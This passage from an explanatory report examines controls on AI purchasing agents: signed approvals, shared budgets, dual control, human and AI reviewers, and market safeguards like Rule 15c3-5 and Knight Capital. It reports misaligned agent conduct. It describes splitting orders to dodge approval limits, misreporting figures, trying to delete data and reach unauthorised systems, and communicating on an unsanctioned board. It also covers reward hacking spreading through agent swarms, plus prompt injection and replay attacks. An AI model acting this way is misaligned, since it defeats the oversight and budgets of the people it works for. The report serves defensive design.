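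The check must also take the transaction's details from a reliable source. *TrustBound* (2026) gives the example of a signed $200 checkout that arrives with a separate note that gives the amount as $1. A check that reads the note would approve $1 and release $200, so the TrustBound software reads amounts only from the signed checkout.

### Results from 48 test cases

Gong and colleagues tested the design on 48 fixtures, which are fixed test cases with a known correct outcome. They wrote twelve for each of four areas: company treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Thirty-six were attacks, eight were legitimate requests, and four were payments for a service that never arrived. They ran all 48 through three setups.

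| Setup | Attacks accepted | Legitimate requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, with no separate check | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Prompt-based policy, with checks in the software that runs the agent | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Authority-Inference Separation | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

The prompt-based setup caught excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates and missing approvals. It let through requests under an outdated policy, prompt injections, changed recipients, changed payment routes, and replays, in which someone reuses a valid approval. Most of these got through because the setup checked the request once and did not check for changes at the point of payment. In the four cases without delivery, only the separated design kept the transaction open instead of marking it complete.

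Gong and colleagues say they expected results of exactly zero or 100%, because each attack targets a mechanism that a setup either has or lacks. A system that compares the recipient with the token will reject a changed recipient every time, unless the code has a bug. The zero therefore shows only that the software does what its designers specified.

The test also used no live language model. The prompt-based setup was ordinary code with certain checks left out, so its 20 failures out of 36 don't measure how often a real model would break a rule in its prompt. The test didn't cover stolen keys, an attacker inside the checking software, or simultaneous requests. The three researchers, all at University College London, wrote both the design and the test cases.

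### What a public ledger can show

Gong and colleagues also considered whether a public ledger, a transaction record that anyone can read, could enforce or prove an agent's authority. A program on a blockchain could refuse any payment without a valid token and mark the nonce as used when the money moves. Outsiders could then check the payment without relying on either company's records.

To see what transaction records contain, researchers collected 1,700 recent transactions on a blockchain called Base, from 18 addresses associated with x402, a protocol for automatic payments over the web. Of these, 1,507 succeeded, and 1,193 were transfers of a digital dollar under a signed authorisation. These transfers totalled about $471. The median was 10 cents and the largest was $25, and a single recipient received 61% of them. The sample consists of each address's latest activity, so it gives little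 indication of how widely agents use x402.

The ledger showed the paying and receiving account addresses, the amounts, the order of payments and the signed terms. It didn't record the payer's mandate, the policy decision or the delivery. An entry for the valves would show that $18,000 moved between two addresses with a valid signature, but not whether an AI agent or a person had started the payment, whether the pump maker had approved the purchase, or whether any valves had arrived. A ledger can enforce authority that a company has already granted, but as Gong and colleagues put it, "it cannot make that authority legitimate".

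### What an approval covers and when to check it again

Two other designs from the same months, EBL-Core and SAGE-Fin, focus more on what can change between approval and payment. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EBL-Core, a set of requirements for releasing one approved action. Its authors all work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE-Fin, which covers trades, customer replies and changes to risk rules. Its authors include staff of OpenAsk, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and the Bank of Hebei.

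| | Authority-Inference Separation | EBL-Core | SAGE-Fin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval fixes | The exact proposal, agent, mandate, policy version, payment route and expiry | The exact action, both layers of policy, the evidence and the circumstances of the decision | The exact action, account, scope, policy, expiry and the conditions that must still hold |
| What the system checks at the point of use | That the token is authentic, matching, current and unused | Everything in the approval, including every rule and piece of evidence | The approval, the current conditions and the type of action |
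| Whether the approval works only once | Yes | Yes | No |

Wu and colleagues work through an example transfer of 7,500 USDC, the digital dollar in the Base sample, to a recipient called Alice. The treasury's request allows up to 10,000. A permanent policy sets the same limit, and a day-to-day policy lowers it to 9,000. The day-to-day policy can tighten the permanent one but cannot loosen it. The system also requires evidence that Alice is on the approved list, that the account has enough money, and that the right people have agreed. If somebody changes the recipient to Bob after approval, or the evidence expires, the transfer fails.

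Under EBL-Core, any change to the policies or the recorded circumstances also cancels the approval. This is safe, but a busy company might have to repeat many approvals because of changes that make no difference. In the example, the recorded circumstances include the account balance, so an unrelated payment from the same account would apparently force the system to approve Alice's transfer again.

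SAGE-Fin instead attaches specific conditions to each approval, such as a maximum loss or calm markets, and checks that they still hold. It also gives each approval a type. A receipt for reserving part of the budget can't authorise an order, because the reservation step doesn't check the current price. Without this distinction, the pump maker's agent might treat a reservation of $18,000 as permission to buy.

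Tang and colleagues wrote 616 test cases, of which their full rules reject 587. A version that checked only when issuing an approval accepted 61 of those 587. The full version accepted none, but this was guaranteed because the full rules define which cases count as wrong. The 61 acceptances are better evidence of what a second check can catch, although only in the researchers' own test cases. Tang and colleagues also report that an unnamed digital-asset platform used the part that checks customer replies, and that an internal review was strongly positive, but they give no figures for its effect.

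### Using one approval twice

SAGE-Fin's prototype keeps no list of used receipts, so it will accept the same receipt again for the same action. An agent that repeats the valve order after a timeout could get both orders through if nothing relevant has changed in between. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

A nonce prevents a duplicate payment only if every server checks the same record. If two servers receive the same token at the same instant, each may find the nonce unused and pay. Wu and colleagues therefore require a single shared record that changes from "issued" to "consumed" in one indivisible step. In each of 100 tests, they sent 32 simultaneous requests for the same approval, and exactly one succeeded.

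In that test, the "payment" happened inside the same program as the record. A real bank or supplier runs its own computers, so the pump maker can't combine its record and the supplier's order into one indivisible step, and a timeout can still leave the company unsure whether its order went through.

*HGC* (Majid, 2026) proposes that the company's system use up the permission for an order just before sending it, so that it never sends the same order twice. If no reply comes back, the system records the outcome as unknown and holds any other order that might be a duplicate until somebody finds out what happened, for instance by looking up the original order in the supplier's system. The hold still applies if the company replaces the agent and the new agent proposes the same purchase under a new order number.

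This caution can cause delays. By default, the hold stops all of the agent's outside actions within the same task, so a lost reply about the valves could also delay the truck. If the system crashes after using up the permission but before sending the order, the valves won't be ordered until someone looks into it. Majid, who lists an email address at SlimX, sets out 13 tests for the design but has not reported building it.

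Duplicate payments can happen without an attacker. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates payment traffic in which 20.3% of payments fail and agents retry 70% of those. Only 35% of the retries reuse the original idempotency key, a reference that lets the recipient recognise a repeat. The other 65% result in a second payment, so about 9% of all payments in the simulation go out twice. The pump maker can reduce this risk by having its own software assign the key, so that the agent can't create a new one for a retry.

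### Two orders at the same time

Suppose the pump maker has two purchasing agents that share the $20,000 budget, and each proposes a $12,000 order at the same moment. The check for each order reads the amount spent so far, which is zero, and approves. The company has now committed $24,000, although each check was correct given the amount it read.

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents that each check only their own spending can't protect a shared budget. More careful checks of the same kind don't help, because none of them includes the agents' total spending.

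The usual remedy is to reserve money before approving an order. The check keeps one record of the whole budget and approves an order only if

**spent + reserved + new order ≤ budget**

The first order reserves $12,000. For the second, the sum is $0 + $12,000 + $12,000 = $24,000, so the check refuses the order. The comparison and the reservation must form one indivisible step, or two orders can again pass the check together. Wei and Xiong prove that under this condition, the total spent and reserved never exceeds the budget. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the technique to a database method that O'Neil published in 1986.

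The delay between checking a budget and recording a cost is longer with agents than in most software. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. It includes a test program that checks the remaining budget, waits for the language model to respond, and only then records the cost. While one agent waits, others can pass the check against the same outdated total. The safer version in the test sets aside the estimated cost before calling the model, then returns whatever the agent doesn't use.

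A company could instead give each of its two agents a separate $10,000 budget. This would prevent them from spending each other's money, but an agent couldn't place a $12,000 order even if the other had nothing to buy.

Deciding when to release a reservation is harder. If the supplier rejects the order, the money can return to the budget at once. After a timeout, the order may still exist, and *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps the reservation until somebody establishes the outcome. This also stops the double valve order. The first $18,000 remains reserved, so a second order, even under a new order number, would bring the total to $36,000 and fail for exceeding the budget. Keeping the reservation wouldn't stop a duplicate of the $90 sample order, because $180 fits within the budget.

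The reservation must also cover the highest possible charge. If the freight company may add up to 5% to its $900 price, the check should reserve $945, as *Proof-Carrying Contracts* recommends for any provider that can exceed a quoted limit.

### One large order in small pieces

Suppose the pump maker requires a manager's approval for any order above $5,000. The agent could buy the 400 valves in four orders of 100, at $4,500 per order. Each order would pass, and the company would spend $18,000 without a manager seeing any of it. The agent could do this without intending to evade the rule. It might have tried the full order, been refused, and found that smaller orders went through.

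*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives a smaller example. An agent may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day, and it makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each is within the purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. Software that checks only single purchases would approve all three. Banking regulators call this problem structuring, in which customers split a transaction to stay below a reporting threshold, and their rules apply to the related transactions as a group.

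The remedy is a cumulative limit. If the pump maker requires approval for any order that brings the week's total with a supplier above $5,000, the first lot of valves still passes. The second would bring the total to $9,000, so it goes to a manager, and the company has risked $4,500 instead of $18,000.

Several details determine whether such a limit works:

- **The period should roll.** With a limit per calendar day, an agent can order just before midnight and again just after. *AESP* (2026) uses rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals instead.
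- **The total should include reservations.** Otherwise an agent could place all four lots before the company pays for the first. The AESP design counts them.
- **The limit should cover the whole company.** Wei and Xiong note that two agents that may each make one purchase will make two. A limit for each agent or task leaves the same opening, so the total should follow the principal.

Even then, the software has to identify which orders belong together. An agent could buy from two suppliers, or buy the valve bodies and seals separately. A total for the whole budget catches both, but would also hold up a department that buys many unrelated things. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents on blockchains, describes the same weakness in rules that are applied to one transaction at a time, and adds that agents can exploit timing.

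### What fixed rules can't judge

Fixed rules work well when the information needed to check a proposal is already on record. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, 112 of the 141 scams that agents fell for were repeat charges or prices above the seller's own list price. Software could catch these by searching past receipts for the same charge or comparing the price with the list price, but the other 29 would have needed a different check.

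Judging whether a price is reasonable is harder, because prices also change in honest sales. In the simulated traffic of *Agentic Commerce Bench*, 14.6% of honest purchases cost over 15% more than the quoted price, while dishonest sellers overcharged by 15% to 70%. If the pump maker rejected any valve priced more than 15% above its $45 quote, it would refuse every overcharge of this kind and about one in seven honest sales. A higher threshold would block fewer honest sellers but let more dishonest ones through. The simulated price ranges overlap by design, so the exact figures matter less than the trade-off.

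Other judgements involve no number. Suppose the pump maker cancelled its new pump on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent orders 400 valves for it. The supplier is on the list, the price is right, the money is available and nobody has used the token before. The order passes every check in this section, but a colleague who had heard about the cancellation would ask why the company still needed the valves. Somebody could add a rule that compares orders with the production plan, but they would have to think of it before the cancellation, and someone would have to keep the plan up to date.

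## Human approval and dual control

A manager who knew about the cancelled pump would have stopped Tuesday's valve order if asked. Asking is easy, because the execution check can hold an order until a person approves it. Choosing which orders a person should see is harder, and so is keeping that person from approving them without looking. Accounts departments have long dealt with both problems, mostly by dividing the work of making a payment among several people.

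### Entering, releasing and reconciling a payment

In a typical accounts department, one clerk enters a payment and a colleague releases it to the bank. A third person handles reconciliation, comparing independent records of the same transaction, such as the company's ledger and the bank statement, to find differences. The release step is an example of dual control, a rule that two separate parties must approve an action, so the proposer can't complete it alone. Segregation of duties is the broader practice of giving different steps to different people, so that nobody can both commit a fraud and hide it.

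| Jobs kept apart | What one person could do with both |
|---|---|
| Entering and releasing | Pay a false invoice, or send $180,000 instead of $18,000 through a typing error, before anyone else looks |
| Releasing and reconciling | Let a bad payment through, then mark it as matching a genuine order |
| Entering and reconciling | Enter the same invoice twice and explain away the duplicate on the bank statement |
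| Changing supplier records and entering payments | Replace the valve supplier's account number with their own, then enter an invoice that looks genuine |

These separations fail if the people involved collude. They also fail, less noticeably, if the releaser trusts the clerk and starts approving payments without reading them, because only one person is then checking each payment even though two sign it. A small company may not have enough office staff to separate the jobs.

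### An agent in the clerk's place

The pump maker's agent takes over the clerk's job of entering payments. The execution check releases routine payments, and a person releases the rest. Passing a proposed action to a person because it meets a stated trigger is called escalation. Whoever reconciles the payments has to get the figures from the bank and the supplier, because the agent may misreport them, as Operator did.

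This division works only if the agent can't also act as the releaser. A human clerk doesn't normally have the manager's password, but an agent that works in the manager's browser may have access to everything the manager is logged in to, including the page with the "approve" button. If approval requests arrive by email and the agent can read and answer email, it could approve its own order. Approval should therefore require something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint on the manager's phone.

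In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published draft guidance for financial firms that applies some of these separations to AI. The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. It also recommends that the staff who monitor an AI system be different from those who designed it. It warns that criminals can use deepfakes to impersonate people authorized to approve large payments, so a video call from the finance director is weak proof of approval.

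The comparison between an agent and a clerk can go too far. The FSB's June draft suggested adapting personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, the FSB removed this from its final guidance in October and wrote instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may pursue goals in unexpected ways. The change seems right for dual control, which works on human staff partly through deterrence. A clerk who expects a colleague to check an invoice risks dismissal and prosecution by faking it. An agent faces neither penalty, so the company has to depend on the releaser finding the error.

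### Why nobody can approve everything

If a company's agents perform 3,000 actions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take 100 hours, which would fill the working day of more than twelve people. If software escalates only 2% of the actions, one reviewer can check those 60 in two hours.

The saving is worthwhile only if the 60 include most of the actions that matter. Suppose 15 of the day's 3,000 actions are wrong. A random 2% would include at least one of them on only about one day in four. Well-chosen triggers might select 12 of the 15, though the other three would go through without review. One in five of the reviewer's requests would then be wrong, compared with one in 200 when reviewing everything, and staying alert is presumably easier when mistakes turn up several times an hour.

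The FSB's June draft also describes real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions as impractical once firms use many agents. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error in any of them, and the draft accepts that detecting these errors may require another AI system. It suggests human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a decision on a health insurance claim. It also calls the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight a common misconception about AI.

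### Approving without looking

The best figures on how people handle approval requests come from programming, where agents ask before they edit files or run commands. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But a person who approves more than nine in ten requests has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

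Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy found that people also give up step-by-step approval as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. That can work for code, because a programmer can usually undo an edit, but a purchasing manager who steps in after an irreversible $18,000 transfer is too late.

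Neither study measured how many requests people approved without reading them. The pump maker could test its own staff by planting orders with known mistakes, such as a wrong account number, and blocking them after the manager's decision. If the manager approves six of 20 planted orders, the miss rate is roughly 30%. Without such a test, a 100% approval rate could mean that the agent makes no mistakes or that the manager never reads the orders.

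The June draft recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's proposals unchanged, a pattern it calls rubber-stamping. It also suggests judging reviewers on the quality of their decisions. Otherwise, a manager with a queue of 60 requests gets most of the blame for delays and little credit for finding a bad invoice.

### Triggers for the valve order

For the valve order, four triggers would cover most of the problems described so far.

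| Trigger | What the software compares | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| New supplier | The supplier's number with the approved list | Confirms that the company exists and sells valves before anyone adds it |
| Changed bank details | The account number on the invoice with the one on file | Phones the supplier on the number already on file |
| Amount | The week's total with this supplier, including reserved money, with a $5,000 limit | Checks whether the company still needs the goods |
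| Irreversibility | The payment method and cancellation terms with a list of those that allow a refund | Looks for a refundable way to pay, or confirms that the risk is acceptable |

The ordinary order for 400 valves exceeds the amount limit at $18,000, so it goes to the manager. The manager's review would probably have stopped Tuesday's order for the cancelled pump, even though nobody had written a rule about cancellations. The $90 sample order passes without review. So does the $900 truck booking, as long as the company can cancel it or pay by a method that allows a refund.

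Changed bank details should trigger a review whatever the amount. If the company accepts a thief's account number on a $90 sample order, it may store the number and use it for an $18,000 order the following week. The reviewer needs to phone the supplier to confirm the change, because a reviewer who only reads the invoice sees the same false account number as the agent. The reviewer should not call a number printed on the invoice, since the thief may have changed that too.

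A rule that requires the manager to approve irreversible payments needs a minimum amount, or the manager would have to approve every parking fee. With a minimum of $500, the manager would have to approve the payment for the truck if the agent used a bank transfer that nobody could recall. The agent might then learn to choose refundable payment methods to avoid the delay, which would suit the company.

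Software outside the agent should apply the triggers, for the same reason that it should enforce spending limits. The FSB's draft mentions another option, having a person step in when the AI system reports low confidence in its output. This could help with unclear requests, but an agent that reports high confidence in the wrong valve will still buy it.

The manager also needs a request that is quick to check. It should show the part number, supplier and account number from the company's own records and mark any differences in the agent's order, because a fluent summary from the agent could make a mistaken order look reasonable. If the manager doesn't answer, the software should hold the order and ask a deputy. Otherwise, an agent could get any purchase through by proposing it during a holiday. A hold could delay valves that must arrive by a fixed date, so the company should choose the deputy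 in advance.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

In its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, the FSB said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval. It also called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, The Express Tribune reported. The FSB said it had strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback on the draft, growing interest among financial firms, and the distinct risks of the technology.

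The June draft gives examples of such triggers. It suggests human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the task a person originally set, and either human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value. It also suggests triggers for changing the form of oversight as an agent's performance changes. For example, the pump maker could lower its $5,000 limit to $1,000 after a run of pricing errors and raise it again once the agent had improved. Setting the transaction value is the hardest decision, and the draft leaves it to each firm, which is reasonable for guidance meant to suit both a large bank and a small insurer.

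The guidance is voluntary and addressed to financial institutions, so a pump maker has no duty to follow it. The pump maker's bank might follow it, and might then ask for a second approval on payments that an agent starts. JPMorgan Chase told the FSB that its governance of agents includes "escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions", ways for people to override an agent, and clear human accountability.

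Approval can't be the only safeguard. DIGIT's final guidance, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), reports that a large life insurance company found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. An agent behaving this way is unlikely to stop and ask for approval, so someone has to remove its access beforehand.

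### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI has taken the opposite approach to triggers in ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026, by requiring the user to approve every purchase. One of OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, helps with the purchase, and the user then reviews the items and the total, selects a card, and approves with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The service was first available to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro who have a US-issued Visa, Mastercard or American Express card.

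This is dual control for consumers, since the agent prepares the payment and the user releases it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that agents pay without access to the card details, so an agent can't skip the approval by typing the card number into a checkout page. This is a stronger safeguard than Operator's, which depended on the model to ask for approval. But the Wallet can protect only payments that go through it. The egg purchase used a card saved with the grocery service, and an agent logged in to such an account might still be able to order there without the Wallet's approval step.

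Households can approve each purchase for now because they buy far fewer things than companies do. Approving five purchases a week at a minute each takes only five minutes. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that this safeguard will not last and shouldn't, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". Wagman expects users to approve their instructions to an agent instead of each transaction, as they already do in AP2's autonomous mode. According to Steele, OpenAI also expects users to delegate more over time.

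Wagman acknowledges what people would lose, using the example of a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman proposes a fuller mandate that records the user's priorities and when the agent must check with the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

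The prediction that this safeguard won't last is probably right, given how readily programmers gave up step-by-step approval. It is less clear that users should give it up. A user asked to approve the flights would have had a good chance of noticing the wrong weekend, and the check would have taken perhaps 20 seconds. Wagman's own escalation condition would bring back approval for this purchase. The disagreement is therefore mostly about cheap or refundable items, such as shampoo, where requiring a fingerprint for every purchase achieves little.

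### A second AI as the checker

If people can review only 2% of actions, a company might have a second AI system check the other 98%. The June draft includes a version of this called "AI-in-the-loop", in which AI monitors the work and alerts people, who remain in control. The firm and its staff stay accountable even when AI does most of the monitoring.

The benefit of a second checker depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each checker misses 10% of faulty orders. If their misses are independent, both miss the same order 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. More generally, the probability that both miss is

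**p² + ρp(1 − p)**

Here p is the probability that one checker misses a faulty order, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. If the misses are independent, both checkers miss the order with probability p². Correlation adds ρ × p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both miss it is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

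Out of 1,000 faulty orders, one checker alone would let through 100. A second checker would miss 10 of those if the two checkers' errors were independent, but 55 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. A company that wrongly assumed independence would expect less than a fifth of the faulty orders that actually get through.

The 0.5 is only an illustration, but there is good evidence that AI models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, and the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. The 60% is not a value for ρ, because it leaves out the questions that only one model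 got wrong, but it makes a ρ of zero hard to defend.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model, in real use, that reviews a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve something. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, a company with 3,000 actions a day would have only about 12 unnecessary reviews. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user asked. That sample is small and comes from programming, and oversteps in purchasing might be easier or harder to catch. Still, a reviewer that misses one overstep in six is better suited to reducing the number of actions a manager has to review than to releasing $18,000 by itself.

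Giving the second checker different information should reduce the correlation between the two checkers' errors more than giving it different wording. If both models read the invoice with the thief's account number, both will probably accept it, even if different companies built them. The trigger for changed bank details catches the thief's account number every time, as long as the supplier file is right. A second model is more useful for questions that rules can't settle, such as whether a valve's description fits the pump's pressure rating. It should check this in the engineers' documents instead of reading the agent's notes.

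### When cheating spreads

Dual control fails when the people involved collude, and something similar can happen among agents without anyone planning it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved test agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its August investigation that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Giving two agents separate roles may therefore not keep them separate in practice.

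*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) examines how reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without properly doing it, spreads between agents. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

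These agents were doing tasks, not checking one another's payments, so the 94% does not predict how checkers would behave. The finding about rejected cheats is still worrying, because checkers have to read bad proposals. A checker that runs on the same model as the purchasing agent and remembers hundreds of earlier cases might pick up the tricks it is supposed to catch. The formula above assumes a fixed miss rate, but exposure could raise both that rate and the correlation. If each checker's miss rate rose from 10% to 30% and the correlation stayed at 0.5, both would miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of faulty orders, nearly twice the 10% that a single unexposed checker would miss.

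The pump maker could limit this by starting each check with an empty memory, hiding other checkers' verdicts, and using a model from a different developer. It would also need a way to notice if these precautions failed, because an order that every checker wrongly approves doesn't trigger an escalation. A person could examine a random 1% of all actions as well as the escalated ones. At 3,000 actions a day, the sample would contain 30 actions and add an hour of work each day.

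## Limits and halts used in financial markets

A person who samples 30 actions a day can't stop an agent that places an order every second. Securities markets have long had this problem, because trading software can send thousands of orders before anyone reads the first. The brokers that send orders hold some of the controls, and the exchanges that match buyers with sellers hold the rest. In the US, the controls apply in roughly this order:

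| Control | Who holds the power | What triggers it | What it costs when wrongly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order | The broker | An order that is too large, badly priced, duplicated or over a credit limit | A customer misses a genuine trade |
| Kill switch | The broker, and often the exchange too | A breached limit, or somebody's decision | The firm can't serve customers or close risky positions |
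| Price bands | The exchanges, under shared rules | A price too far from the share's recent average | Trading stops although the new price was right |
| Market-wide halt | The exchanges, under shared rules | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in a day in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies | Nobody can sell, including people who need the cash |
| Cancellation of clearly erroneous trades | Exchange officials | A completed trade at an obviously wrong price | An innocent buyer or seller loses a trade they relied on |

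Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade until it settles, also hold collateral against losses that get past these controls.

### What a broker must check

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made the broker's limits compulsory through Rule 15c3-5, introduced in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers firms that can send orders directly to an exchange, including firms that lend this access to customers. Before the rule, some brokers let fast-trading customers send unchecked orders under the broker's name.

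The rule requires a broker to limit total exposure by setting credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for itself as a whole, and blocking orders that would exceed them. The broker's systems must also reject as erroneous any orders that fall outside set ranges for price or size or appear to be duplicates. They must apply the price and size ranges over short periods as well as to single orders, since a fault may produce a stream of orders that each look normal. According to SEC staff, other required controls block trading in restricted securities, keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems and send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

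For the pump maker, the total threshold corresponds to the $20,000 budget. The check for erroneous orders would stop an order for 4,000 valves or one priced at $450 per valve, and the check for duplicates would stop the second order sent after a timeout.

All these controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's assurance that its own software has limits doesn't satisfy the rule. SEC staff have allowed one exception, which the National Law Review summarises. A broker may assign specific regulatory controls by contract to a client that is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account. A broker may also use risk software from an independent company, but it must keep exclusive control of the software and examine it directly instead of relying on the seller's description.

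This requirement would be worth copying for AI agents, because many companies will rent their agents from outside suppliers. Suppose the supplier also provides the settings page where the pump maker enters its $20,000 limit. A faulty update could break the agent and the limit at the same time, and anyone who broke into the supplier's systems could raise the limit before using the agent to spend. The supplier might also earn a fee on each purchase, which would give it little reason to enforce the limit strictly.

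The pump maker could instead set the limit at its bank, or in payment software that the agent's supplier has no password for. It could buy that software from another company, as brokers do. A small manufacturer can't review the code, but it can submit a test payment of $20,001 and see whether the software blocks it.

### Knight Capital

In August 2012, a software fault that ran for about 45 minutes cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, was subject to Rule 15c3-5 at the time. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

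Knight's order router, SMARS, took each customer's "parent" order and sent it to the market as one or more "child" orders. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server and nobody checked the work, so Power Peg stayed there.

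Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. On 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete, but this information never reached the router.

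Knight turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy later. The errors also moved prices for other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

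Knight had some warning. Its systems sent 97 emails mentioning an error, "Power Peg disabled", between about 8:01 and 9:30, when the market opened. But the company hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading opened, senior staff saw unusually large positions building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to an order. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked in one attempt to fix the problem, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

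### Loss as rate multiplied by time

The size of a loss like this depends on how fast the system loses money and how long it keeps running:

**L = r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_stop)**

Here L is the loss and r is the loss per minute. The three times are how long it takes to notice the fault, decide to intervene, and then halt the system. For Knight, r was about $460 million ÷ 45 minutes = $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. This is an average, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares.

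Senior staff saw the positions at the opening, so they probably spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. They were looking for the cause, but they didn't need to know it to disconnect the router. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight most needed an automatic limit at the router's exit, the last point before orders reached the market. It had checks further upstream, but the 212 customer orders that passed through them were ordinary and gave no grounds for rejection. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault at once.

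The account where the positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. Knight built up $6.65 billion in positions over the 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, a connected limit would have stopped the router in about one second. Knight eventually lost around 7% of the value of its positions, which on $2 million would be only $140,000. Orders already on their way to the market would have added to that loss, but would not have brought it close to $460 million.

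The SEC pointed out that a second technician could also have prevented the failure by noticing the missed server. But that check would have caught only this mistake, whereas a limit on the total works whatever the cause. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

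Rule 15c3-5 already required the limit that Knight lacked, but Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls under the rule and concluded that they were sufficient. According to the SEC, the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and didn't consider what would happen if the router failed. A company reviewing its AI purchasing agent could easily make the same mistake by testing that the approval screen works without asking how much the agent could spend if it bypassed the screen.

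### When to use a kill switch

A kill switch immediately stops everything a system is doing. At a broker, it blocks new orders and usually cancels those that haven't yet traded. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for SMARS. After Knight's losses, US exchanges introduced their own kill switches, which can cut off a broker that exceeds a limit the broker set for itself.

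People hesitate to use a kill switch because a false alarm has an obvious cost, while waiting may cost nothing. A firm can work out in advance when waiting is the worse choice. If p is the probability that the fault is real, t is the number of extra minutes spent investigating, and c is the cost of an unnecessary halt, the firm should halt when

**p × r × t > c**

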